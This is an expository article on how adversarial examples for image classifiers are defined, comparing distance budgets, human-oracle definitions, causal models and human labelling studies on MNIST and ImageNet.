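# What counts as a semantically meaningful adversarial example

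## Background: small changes, unchanged meaning and causal models

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. In a familiar example, a program that identifies animals labels a photograph of a panda correctly but gives another animal's name to an altered copy that looks the same to a person. According to Goodfellow (2018), *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013 and introduced the term. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year. Calling the second output wrong assumes that the altered picture still shows a panda. Nobody disputes this for a panda under faint noise, but whether the correct label stays the same is open to dispute for many other inputs and alterations, and researchers have settled the question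 in quite different ways.

### Classifiers and the distance formula

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A grey-scale image x is a list of numbers, one per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The correct label y comes from outside the model, usually from a person who looked at the image when the dataset was built.

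Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, give the usual definition in a compact form. Start from an input that the model gets right, so that f(x) = y. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for an Lp norm, which measures the difference between two images by raising the absolute difference at each pixel to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, and L∞ is the largest difference at any one pixel.

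A 3×3 grid of pixels is enough to show how the three behave. Each pixel is 0 for blank paper or 1 for ink, and the middle column is inked to form a letter I.

```
letter I      faint noise        one pixel added    moved right
0  1  0       0.1  0.9  0.1      0  1  0            0  0  1
0  1  0       0.1  0.9  0.1      0  1  0            0  0  1
0  1  0       0.1  0.9  0.1      0  1  1            0  0  1
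```

| Change to the letter I | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Letter a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 9 | √(9 × 0.01) = 0.3 | 0.1 | I |
| One pixel added | 1 | 1 | 1 | L |
| Moved one column right | 6 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 1 | I |

Any L2 limit large enough to allow the moved I also allows the L. Those two changes are the same size under L∞, and the faint noise is the largest change under L0.

It is well established that models fail within very small perturbation budgets. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier of the time, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no eye can detect. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that a convolutional network with random weights will very probably reverse a yes-or-no answer after one computed step away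 from the input. For an image of d numbers, the step's L2 length is of order 1/√d of the image's own. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a √d of about 388, so the step is a fraction of one per cent of the image's length, up to a constant that depends on the network's design. The theorem concerns untrained networks, so it is more relevant to the architecture than to any particular product.

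The definition has no term for the correct label of x′. It reuses the original label y, assuming that no change within distance ε could alter the correct label. Goodfellow explains that having people label every image an attack produces is slow and expensive, so researchers give images close to a known image the same label. He sees no value in small changes for their own sake and thinks ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's class. He calls this setup a toy game that is good for basic research because its rules are clear and defenses still fail.

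### Where distance and meaning part

Some twenty years before anyone spoke of adversarial examples, researchers knew that pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker took a handwritten 3 on a 16-by-16 grid, slid it sideways and measured its L2 distance from the original. The distance rose linearly from the first pixel of movement, although any reader would still see the same 3. They also showed a 9 that was closer in pixel distance to a certain 4 than to another 9, because the second 9 was tilted and had a thinner line.

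Their remedy was a distance that ignored small changes of seven kinds: shifts in two directions, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching, and line thickness. It measured how far apart two digits remained after small adjustments of each kind. On digits from American mail, a program that copied the label of the nearest stored example made 5.9% errors with Euclidean distance and 2.6% with the new one. The gain came from knowledge about handwriting, and they noted its limits. Thickening a line doesn't change which digit it is, but speech has no equivalent change. Rotation is safe only in small amounts, since a 6 turned far enough is a 9.

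Shifts and rotations also fool classifiers. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width, which is three pixels for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They tried a grid of combinations on each image and kept the worst. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on the larger ones of ImageNet. These figures are for 2017 networks, but whether a changed image falls within a norm budget does not depend on the network. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) measured scaled, rotated and shifted copies of the entire CIFAR-10 test set, and none fell within the commonly used budgets. Under the norm-bounded definition, then, none of these errors involves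 an adversarial example.

The opposite mismatch is worse, because the formula then counts a correct answer as an error. One short stroke down the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8. A model that now outputs "8" is right, but if the stroke fits the budget, the formula records a successful attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a real MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. The paper also includes a pair of photographs in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random speckle of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

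Some norms track changes in meaning better than others. Goodfellow searched MNIST for the closest pair of images with different labels and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2. A 4 with random noise added was 4.8 from its clean original, so L2 puts the noisy 4 further away than a different digit. In L∞, the noise measures only 0.3, and no two digits of different classes were closer than 0.76, though he left out the 1s because many look like 7s. He explains that an L∞ limit prevents an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels and so drawing or erasing a whole stroke. But the 0.76 gap describes only images already in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues made new ones by hand, within an L∞ limit of 0.4, and people settled on a different digit for 88% of them.

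Tramèr and colleagues argue that building a distance aligned with meaning is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. A distance is aligned with meaning if, for every input x, all inputs that share x's correct label lie closer to x than all inputs that do not. With such a distance, a classifier could keep one labelled example per class, give each new input the label of the nearest example, and never be wrong. A distance can still work well over a limited range, like the one for mailed digits, but the argument rules out a general formula that makes determining what an image means easier than recognising the image.

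### Four requirements that often go under one name

Much of the confusion arises because writers use the word "imperceptible" for several different things. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that locates objects in CT scans, requires that people not notice the perturbation and treats this as ensuring that the scan's semantic content stays the same. But if a lesion is barely visible, fading it into the grain can change the correct label from "lesion" to "no lesion" without someone who compares the two scans seeing a difference. Such a change satisfies imperceptibility (an observer does not notice the change) but not label preservation (the correct label stays the same). *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, lists the two as separate conditions.

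A pirated boxing match is the reverse case. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they looked for real attackers to whom the usual rules might apply. Someone pirating a pay-per-view fight must get past software that matches streams against the copyrighted original. Pirates crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Every viewer can see these changes, but none of them minds because it is still the same fight.

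An altered input is plausible if it passes for an ordinary member of its kind when seen without the original. The 8 made from a 3 may be entirely plausible, even though its label has changed. Attacks that shift the hues of a photograph tend to have the opposite problem. The object stays the same, but *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes the results of such methods as unrealistic and easy for people to notice, though it says this only in passing while introducing a rival method.

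Which changes an attacker can make depends on what the attacker has access to. Carlini and Wagner's lowest-bit alterations preserve the label, escape notice and look like ordinary photographs, but someone who can only put tape on a road sign cannot produce them. A malware author can easily delete the harmful code from a program, but the detector would then be correct to pass the file, since it is no longer malware. For attacks on Android malware detectors, *DroidBreaker* (2026) sets out four separate conditions from Pierazzi and colleagues: the changes must be feasible, the program's behaviour must be preserved, the result must be plausible, and simple preprocessing must not undo the change. It does not enforce plausibility, on the ground that nobody had tested the notion empirically.

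That choice is defensible, because three of the four requirements depend on the attacker's circumstances. Gilmer and colleagues ask in each case who the human observer is and what that person wants. The boxing fans want the pirate to succeed. When someone posts an intimate picture of another person to harass them and tries to get it past an automatic filter, the viewers are bystanders, and the picture need only show the victim clearly. A hidden command to a voice assistant must not alarm a listener in the room, though this case makes sense only with extra assumptions about the device. None of the three attackers needs to make a change that a person could not find by comparing the result with an original.

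Label preservation is different, because without it the model's new answer may be correct. How strict it must be varies: the harasser's picture must still show one particular person, while some spammers are content to get any advertisement through the filter. Label preservation also requires an original input to compare against. Goodfellow counts as adversarial a photograph he took of an apple inside a mesh bag, chosen because the odd setting would fool a model, though there was no earlier picture for it to differ from. Such an input needs only a correct label, and he insists that human perception is the best available approximation to that label, not its definition.

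### A causal model of one photograph

A distance compares two finished images. A structural causal model instead describes what produced an image, so we can work out which of its causes a change has altered. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a set of assignments Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ). Each variable Xᵢ is determined by its direct causes PAᵢ, called its parents, and a noise term Uᵢ that stands for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := means that the right side produces the left, so changing the left side does not change the right.

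Take a photograph of a car on a road, and let the label be whether a car is there.

```
place        P := U_P                      town or country
car          C := f_C(P, U_C)              1 if there is a car, otherwise 0
buildings    B := f_B(P, U_B)              1 if buildings line the road, otherwise 0
sunlight     S := U_S                      from 0 (dark) to 1 (full sun)
shadow       H := 0.6 × C × S              light the car keeps off the road beside it
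photograph   X := f_X(C, B, S, H, U_X)     U_X includes the grain of the camera
```

The shadow is a child of two parents, the car and the sunlight. Two variables that share a child are co-parents, so sunlight is a co-parent of the car. The buildings are also a co-parent of the car, because the buildings and the car both affect the photograph. Sunlight and buildings are nuisance variables here because they affect the photograph but should not affect the answer to "is there a car?"

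Place is a confounder, a common cause that makes cars and buildings appear together although neither causes the other. Suppose that half of all photographs come from towns, that cars appear in 80% of town pictures and 20% of country ones, and that buildings appear in 90% of town pictures and 10% of country ones. Then 90% of the pictures with buildings are from towns, and the share of them with a car is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Now suppose a film crew puts up false house fronts along every road. This is an intervention, written do(B = 1), where B is 1 if a picture shows buildings and 0 if not. It replaces the equation for B with a constant and cuts the arrow from place to buildings. The share of pictures with a car is now 50%, the same as before the crew arrived. A classifier that had learned to take buildings as a sign of cars would be wrong far more often on these roads.

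An intervention on the car works in the same way. Under do(C = 0), the car and its shadow disappear and the photograph changes, but the place, buildings and sunlight stay the same because an intervention affects only what is downstream of it. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) illustrates this with a car on a bridge. The bridge can stay as it is if the car is removed, but the car cannot stay where it is if the bridge is removed. Replacing one equation while keeping the others assumes that a change to one mechanism leaves the rest unchanged, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

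An intervention describes what photographs in general would look like, whereas a counterfactual describes how one particular photograph would have looked without the car, given the same road, moment and camera grain. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction. As a numerical example, let the brightness of the strip of road beside the car be X := S − H + U_X, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The strip's measured brightness is 0.35, and S is 0.8, judging from the open road further on.

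1. Infer the noise. With the car present, H = 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the equation predicts 0.32. The remaining 0.03 is U_X.
2. Set the variable. Replace the equation for the car with C := 0.
3. Recompute its effects. H is now 0, and the strip's brightness is 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83.

Painting road over only the car's pixels would leave the strip at 0.35, so the image would still have a shadow but no object casting it. This edit is closer to the original photograph in L2 distance than the true counterfactual is, because it changes fewer pixels.

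Something close to these steps can be done with a real camera. For *ObjectDrop* (2024), a method for removing objects from pictures, professional photographers fixed a camera on a tripod, photographed a scene, removed one object and photographed the scene again. They did this 2,500 times. The tripod and the short interval between photographs keep the noise nearly constant, and the object's shadow and reflections disappear with it. *What Do They See?* (2026) also uses the word "counterfactual", but for something weaker. It uses an image generator to erase single objects from road scenes, with the intended change confined to a mask over the object. The result matches the causal definition only where the object had no effects outside its mask.

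Photographs alone cannot determine a causal model's equations. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that when two things are correlated, the data fit equally well whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a third causes both. Even a correct graph does not determine the counterfactuals, because different equations can produce the same probabilities. Suppose the grain in the example is equally likely to brighten or darken the strip by any given amount. Reversing its sign in the equation whenever a car is present then leaves the probability of every photograph unchanged, with or without an intervention. But the first step now gives a noise of −0.03, and the road without the car comes out at 0.77 instead of 0.83.

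## Definitions that put a human judge in the formula

The distance formula reuses the original's label, so nobody has to look at the altered input. Other definitions require someone to look. Write O(x) for the label that a human judge gives to an input x. The judge may be one person or a group, and machine-learning papers usually call it the oracle. An adversarial example is then any input x′ that an attacker has made for which

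f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

Tramèr and colleagues treat this as the broadest definition. It needs neither an original input nor a perturbation budget. They also let O return a "garbage" label, written ⊥, for inputs that belong to none of the classes. A digit classifier always outputs a digit, so under the inequality alone, every meaningless scribble would be an adversarial example. To avoid this, they require the classifier to agree with O only when O returns a label other than ⊥.

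### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues express the same broad idea in words, defining an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. An adversary must supply the input, but it need not be special in any other way. They then sort attacks by what the attacker is free to do.

| Kind of attack | Who picks the starting input | What the result must satisfy |
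|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | No person can detect a change |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | It clearly shows the same thing, such as the same person |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | A person would take it for a real input |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries some payload, such as any cat, or malware that works |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing |

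Most of these conditions need a human judge, though for malware a test of the program's behavior can replace the judge. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to meet the first condition and found none.

They tried the second condition on MNIST digits. Their attack could change any background pixel by any amount, except those within two steps of a bright pixel. The digit stays legible because the attack never touches it. The best MNIST defense of the time, built to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, failed on every image. The changes were so large that any Lp budget wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so a larger ε cannot make the distance formula preserve content.

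*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) turned the broad definition into rules for a proposed contest in which models tell birds from bicycles. A model may answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, but it must get at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures right, so it can't abstain on everything. Attackers receive the model's code and weights and may submit any picture. They win if every judge agrees that the picture unambiguously shows one of the two and the model confidently names the other.

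At least three paid judges say whether each picture contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, counting toys and paintings. A judge who picks "definitely yes" also declares that they are confident no other judge would guess "no". The judge then outlines the largest bird or bicycle and confirms that it is complete, unobstructed and real. The object must fill at least half the picture. One unsure judge is enough to reject a submission, and a defender who still finds an accepted picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

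These rules make O a procedure with a written record, which improves on leaving "the correct label" undefined, but they exclude many errors that matter. The paper's first example of a dangerous mistake is a self-driving car that predicts with high confidence that nobody is in front of it. Yet a picture of a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van would fail the contest's validity test.

### Two opposite failures

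An attacker can alter a picture so that the model wrongly changes its answer or wrongly keeps it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) define each failure separately in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In both definitions, an algorithm A turns a legitimate input x into x′. G is the classifier's output at a chosen stage, which can be an internal layer, the scores or the final answer.

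```
perturbation-based:   ‖G(x′) − G(x)‖ > δ    and   O(x′) = O(x)
invariance-based:       G(x′) = G(x)        and   O(x′) ≠ O(x)
```

δ sets how far the output must move. A limit on the size of the input change, ‖x′ − x‖ < ε, is optional. The first line explicitly requires the label to be preserved. A model that answers "3" to every picture shows why one definition is not enough. It has no perturbation-based adversarial examples, but any edit that turns a 3 into another digit is an invariance-based one.

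The notation does not require O to be a person, and Jacobsen and colleagues also work through a problem in which O is a calculation. Points lie on two spheres with a common centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions, and the correct label is the sphere a point lies on. Their classifier computes a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates, yet it is almost perfect on test data. The invariance-based attack starts with a point on the inner sphere and enlarges the other ten coordinates until the full length is 1.3, which moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output. The perturbation-based attack starts on the outer sphere. It shrinks the 490 coordinates and enlarges the ten to compensate, which changes the classifier's output while the point stays on its sphere. An accurate classifier of this kind has no perturbation-based examples on the inner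 sphere and no invariance-based ones on the outer, so a test for only one kind of failure would miss the other.

In their later paper, Tramèr and colleagues tightened the invariance-based definition. They made the size limit compulsory, since otherwise an attacker holding an 8 could simply hand over some ordinary digit that the model already mistakes for an 8. They also required O(x′) ≠ ⊥, so that ruining a digit does not count as changing it. With the judge in the formula, they could define the smallest change that gives an input a different real label:

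ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

For the letter I on the 3×3 grid, adding one pixel makes an L, so ε\* is at most 1 in L2, while the I moved one column to the right is 2.45 away. Suppose a designer trains a model to give the same answer everywhere within some L2 budget of the I. However good the training method is, a budget of 1 or more makes the model call the L an I, and a smaller budget doesn't guarantee the right answer on the moved I.

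### Annotators' labels and ratings

*SCOOTER* replaces the single judge with a distribution of answers. P_H(y | x) is the share of human annotators who give image x the label y, and R_H(x) is a person's rating of how modified the image looks. An altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

1. argmax P_H(y | x′) = argmax P_H(y | x), meaning that the annotators' most common label is the same for both images;
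2. f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′), meaning that the model gives a different label;
3. |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, meaning that the average ratings of altered and real images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, which the paper sets at 0.2.

The definition has two premises. The first is that the original has exactly one correct label and the model got it right. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a misclassified image unchanged and claim success, or push the model from one acceptable label to another. Gilmer and colleagues treat the first of these as a serious threat and call it the test set attack, so the two papers disagree about what counts as an attack. The second premise is that the alteration must not be one defined by a pixel-space Lp limit, which excludes ordinary noise attacks.

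The paper's third condition, Δ-imperceptibility, measures plausibility despite its name, because raters judge the altered image on its own. The standard is the source of the original images. ImageNet photographs are often old, small and badly lit, so an altered image that is odd in those ways can pass. If the expectation averages over images as well as raters, a few glaring edits can also pass among many discreet ones.

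### A probability instead of a limit

All the definitions so far answer yes or no. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe adversarial examples as samples from a probability distribution:

p_adv(x′ | x, t) ∝ p_vic(x′ | t) × p_dis(x′ | x).

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term, p_vic, is high where the attacked classifier, called the victim, gives t a high score. The second, p_dis, is high where x′ is close to x in meaning. In the simplest version, p_vic is proportional to exp(−c₂ × loss), where the loss is small when the classifier predicts t, and p_dis is proportional to exp(−c₁ × D(x, x′)) for some distance D. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each term. Zhang and colleagues prove that with these choices the samples match those from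 a standard randomised search for small, effective perturbations.

With squared L2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original. On the 3×3 grid, with c₁ = 1 and scores scaled so that the original I scores 1, the I under faint noise scores exp(−0.09) = 0.91, the L scores exp(−1) = 0.37, and the I moved one column over scores exp(−6) = 0.0025. The L is therefore about 150 times as probable as the moved I, even though the moved I is still the correct letter.

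Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the bell curve with a generative model, a network that learns what a set of related images looks like. For digits, they choose transformations that they "subjectively believe" keep the meaning, such as shifts, rotations and mild warping, apply them to the original and train the network on the results. For photographs, they fine-tune a broadly pretrained image generator on the original alone. A person makes the judgment before the attack, by choosing the transformations or trusting the generator.

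The product does not include O(x′), and the victim term can pull an image towards actually being a t. When Zhang and colleagues used the L2 version, the samples showed traces of both digits. They tuned every method until about 90% of the altered digits kept their meaning, but they still had to check this with people afterwards. Five annotators read the original digit in 92.6% of the new method's samples. The other 7.4% would fail a definition that explicitly required the label to be preserved.

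### Four changes under every definition

Take four changes, starting each time from a picture that the model labels correctly:

- Faint noise, within the budget, on a photograph of a bird. The model now says "bicycle".
- A handwritten 3 moved three pixels sideways, which exceeds the budget. The model now says "5".
- A stroke, within the budget, that turns a 3 into an 8. The model either keeps saying "3" or says "8".
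- A red bicycle turned green, tyres included, which exceeds the budget. The model now says "bird", and people still say "bicycle".

The table's entries hold if the contest rules extend to digits, the judges are unanimous and the model is confident. For the probabilistic version, the table shows how large the product is when the target is the model's new answer, except for the stroke, where the target is "8".

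| Definition | Faint noise | Moved digit | Stroke, model says "3" | Stroke, model says "8" | Recoloured bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance budget | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues, broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gilmer and colleagues, content-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jacobsen and colleagues, perturbation-based | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
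| Jacobsen and colleagues, invariance-based | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *SCOOTER* | No, if an Lp limit defines the noise | Yes, if ratings stay within Δ | No | No | Only if ratings stay within Δ |
| Zhang and colleagues, L2 term | High | Low | Low | Fairly high | Low |
| Zhang and colleagues, learned from shifts and rotations | Depends on the fit | High | Low | Low, if the fit is good | Low, unless the chosen changes include colour |

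The distance budget gives the wrong verdict in both stroke columns, faulting the model that outputs "8" and accepting the one that outputs "3". Every definition that relies on a judge's view of the altered picture accepts "8". These definitions also treat "3" as a mistake, and differ only on whether to call it an adversarial example. They disagree more substantially about the recoloured bicycle, because only *SCOOTER* makes the verdict depend on whether people suspect editing, which they probably would on seeing a green tyre.

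The verdicts also depend on the question the judge answers. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, the human answer h(x) consists of a score from 0 to 3 for how sure an observer is that the scan contains an object, and the position of the object's centre. A valid attack must keep h(x′) = h(x). Shifting the scan sideways is therefore not a valid attack, because it moves the object's centre, although the same shift would leave a digit's label unchanged.

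### Whether a person can be fooled

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object to all definitions of this type because, if an error is a departure from the human answer, people can never err. If the judge takes the model's place, f and O are the same function, and f(x′) ≠ O(x′) becomes O(x′) ≠ O(x′), which no input satisfies. The same substitution makes both of Jacobsen and colleagues' definitions contradictory if G is the judge's final answer. Under *SCOOTER*, an individual can be wrong by departing from the most common label, but the majority cannot.

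For some tasks the objection has an easy answer. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what people guess in a hurry, and a model should give the correct answer even if most people guess wrong. The objection is harder to answer for pictures, because an altered photograph probably no longer matches any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues admit that it is philosophically difficult to say what its true class is.

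They reply by treating the label that people gave the clean image as the truth, so any other answer to the altered image is an error, whether a machine or a person gives it. This avoids the circularity but brings back the distance formula's assumption that small changes don't alter the correct label. When the added stroke turns a digit into an 8, everyone who correctly reads it as an 8 would count as fooled.

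The assumption is reasonable for their experiment. They chose visible changes that they judged would not alter the answer of someone with unlimited time, then showed the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second. In effect, they use an unhurried viewer's answer as the truth and try to fool a hurried viewer. They concede that fooling unhurried people would require a better source of truth than human labelling. Such a source sometimes exists, as with the CT scans above, which show a plastic test block with inserts of known size. An observer who sees nothing where there is an insert is wrong. Yet the network in that study learns to reproduce the observers' scores, so their mistakes count as correct labels in its training.

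Elsayed and colleagues leave imperceptibility out of the definition because if a person's answer changes, what the person perceives has changed. This is an argument against requiring the altered picture to look the same as its original. It is not an argument against requiring the picture to look plausible, since a viewer can mistake a spider for a snake without suspecting that anyone edited the picture.

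### Which judges, and what they see

Human judges can disagree about a label, and each paper handles disagreement differently. Suppose a faint stroke is added to a 3, six judges out of ten still say "3", four say "8", and the model classifies it as "8". Under Brown and colleagues' rules, the picture is invalid. Under *SCOOTER*, the first two conditions hold, so the model has made an error, even though four of the ten judges chose the same label. The premise of a single correct label does not resolve this, because it applies to the original picture and the attack created the ambiguity. If six judges instead said "8", four said "3", and the model output "3", Tramèr and colleagues would not count the label as changed, because they require 70% agreement.

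The choice of rule can alter published figures. Jacobsen and colleagues report that 48 of 100 altered digits met the 70% threshold for a new label and 18 did not meet it for any label, but their headline success rate is 55%, apparently because it counts the most common answer. Requiring unanimity suits a contest, where a disputed picture would decide a prize, but it is a poor choice for estimating how often a model fails on unclear inputs, because it discards them.

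O also depends on the judge's expertise. ImageNet has labels such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" that most people cannot apply, so Elsayed and colleagues merged its classes into broad ones such as dog and cat. An edit that turned one breed into another would still be labelled "dog" by their viewers, but a breeder would change the label. Whether the judge can see the change matters too. *SCOOTER* excludes colour-blind participants on the grounds that they would overrate how well recolouring attacks hide.

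Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people notice a change depends on how long they have to view the image and whether they have any reason to look for a change. A claim that people cannot tell two images apart is therefore incomplete unless it states the viewing conditions.

Showing annotators the original image changes the question they answer. Zhang and colleagues' annotators saw altered digits alone and named them, but for ImageNet they saw the original and altered photographs together and had to pick the altered one. If the two were indistinguishable, annotators would choose wrongly about half the time. They chose wrongly in 31.2% of pairs with the gentlest setting of the new method, and in 2.6% with NCF, a recolouring method. These figures measure imperceptibility and can't establish whether NCF preserved the labels, because annotators did not have to say what the photographs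 showed.

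## Studies that show altered images to people

Researchers who show people an altered image can ask what it depicts or whether it looks altered. In the first studies described here, which used handwritten digits, researchers asked only what the image depicted. In a later study, 346 people rated photographs only on whether they looked altered.

### Building a digit that people will read differently

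An invariance-based attack needs an image that people read differently from its original even though the two are close in distance. Jacobsen and colleagues make such images without consulting a classifier. They search for a small change that turns one digit into another, ask people whether it worked, and only then check which models kept the old answer. Their L0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. For an 8, it works like this:

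1. Take every MNIST training image that is not an 8, leaving out the fifth that look least typical.
2. Make copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
3. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels whose brightness differs by more than half the full range.
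5. Group the marked pixels into clusters. In the example, one cluster makes the 8 into a 3, and the others only alter the shape of the strokes.
6. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, which gives eight candidates if there are three clusters. A network that has learned to generate digits scores how likely each candidate is, so nobody has to inspect them all.

The trimming in the last three steps halves the number of altered pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

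An L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to the same amount, so the attack can change them all. It picks a suitable target digit (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel towards it as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.3, the attack can draw a new stroke only at a strength of 0.3 and fade an old one only from 1 to 0.7, so the old digit usually stays more visible. With 0.4, the new stroke reaches 0.4 and the old one falls to 0.6, which makes the two much harder to tell apart.

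### Whether people changed their answer

For the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, 40 people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered images in the study, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless answers are unlikely to explain disagreement about the altered digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on how much each image could change.

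| How the digit was altered | People gave a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The first two figures are probably a little too high. Under the 70% agreement rule, Jacobsen and colleagues' count for L0 falls to 48 out of 100, and their count for L∞ falls to 14. Tramèr and colleagues say that 55 of the L0 digits met the 70% rule, but they also report 34 with an unchanged label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100. Even by the lower count, the attack turned about half the digits into different ones by changing roughly 3% of their pixels.

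The researchers then gave the successful images to classifiers. In the 2019 paper, the models built to resist perturbation attacks agreed with people on at most 58% of the L0 images and at most 5% of the L∞ images, which is one image out of 21. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that training for robustness makes models more prone to this error, but their undefended model agreed with people on 54% and 0%, no better than several of the robust ones. The 2020 paper supports the conclusion better, since its undefended model, a ResNet-18, scored 80% and 33%.

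The table below combines two sets of results from Tramèr and colleagues. "Robust accuracy", the usual measure, is the share of images on which the model still gives the original label under attack. "Agreement" is the share of successful invariance images on which the model gives the label people gave. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked copies of its training images. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") is another way to build robust digit classifiers.

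| Model | Robust accuracy, L0 of 25 | Agreement, L0 | Robust accuracy, L∞ of 0.3 | Agreement, L∞ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

The two models with the best L∞ robustness never gave the label that people gave. A model can get such robustness by rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying. This removes faint noise, but it also removes a stroke drawn at a strength of 0.4, even if a person can see that the stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

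These models differ in more than robustness, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. A cleaner test was to train one network design repeatedly, with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network's labels matched people's on the invariance images. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% robust accuracy against attacks of 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4, so the protection did not extend beyond the training budget. The damage did, because a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance images made with budgets of 0.3 and above.

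### Why one budget cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this trade-off arises with any distance measure that does not match meaning. Let x₂ be the nearest image to x with a different real label, at distance ε\*(x), and let x₁ be an image further away that still has x's label y. In the earlier example of the letter I, x₂ is the L and x₁ is the moved I. Suppose we train a model to give the same answer everywhere within ε of x.

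- If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), the model may get x₁ wrong, which would be a perturbation-based error.
- If ε is ε\*(x) or more, a model that meets its training goal labels x₂ as y, which is an invariance-based error.

Both errors follow from the training goal, so the argument doesn't show that every classifier must make one of them. A model that always agreed with people would make neither. It would do badly on the usual robustness measure at large budgets, because that measure counts its correct answer at x₂ as a failure. Past a certain budget, a model can raise its robustness score only by giving wrong answers.

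That point comes at a different budget for each image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into one another than others, so a single budget for a whole dataset can be too large for one digit and too small for another.

A model can ignore strokes people rely on and still do well on ordinary test images, partly because MNIST has wide gaps between its classes. The closest pair of images from different classes that Goodfellow found was 0.76 apart in L∞, so a model can give each image's label to every point within 0.3 of it without contradiction. The altered digits lie in the gaps, where the dataset has no examples.

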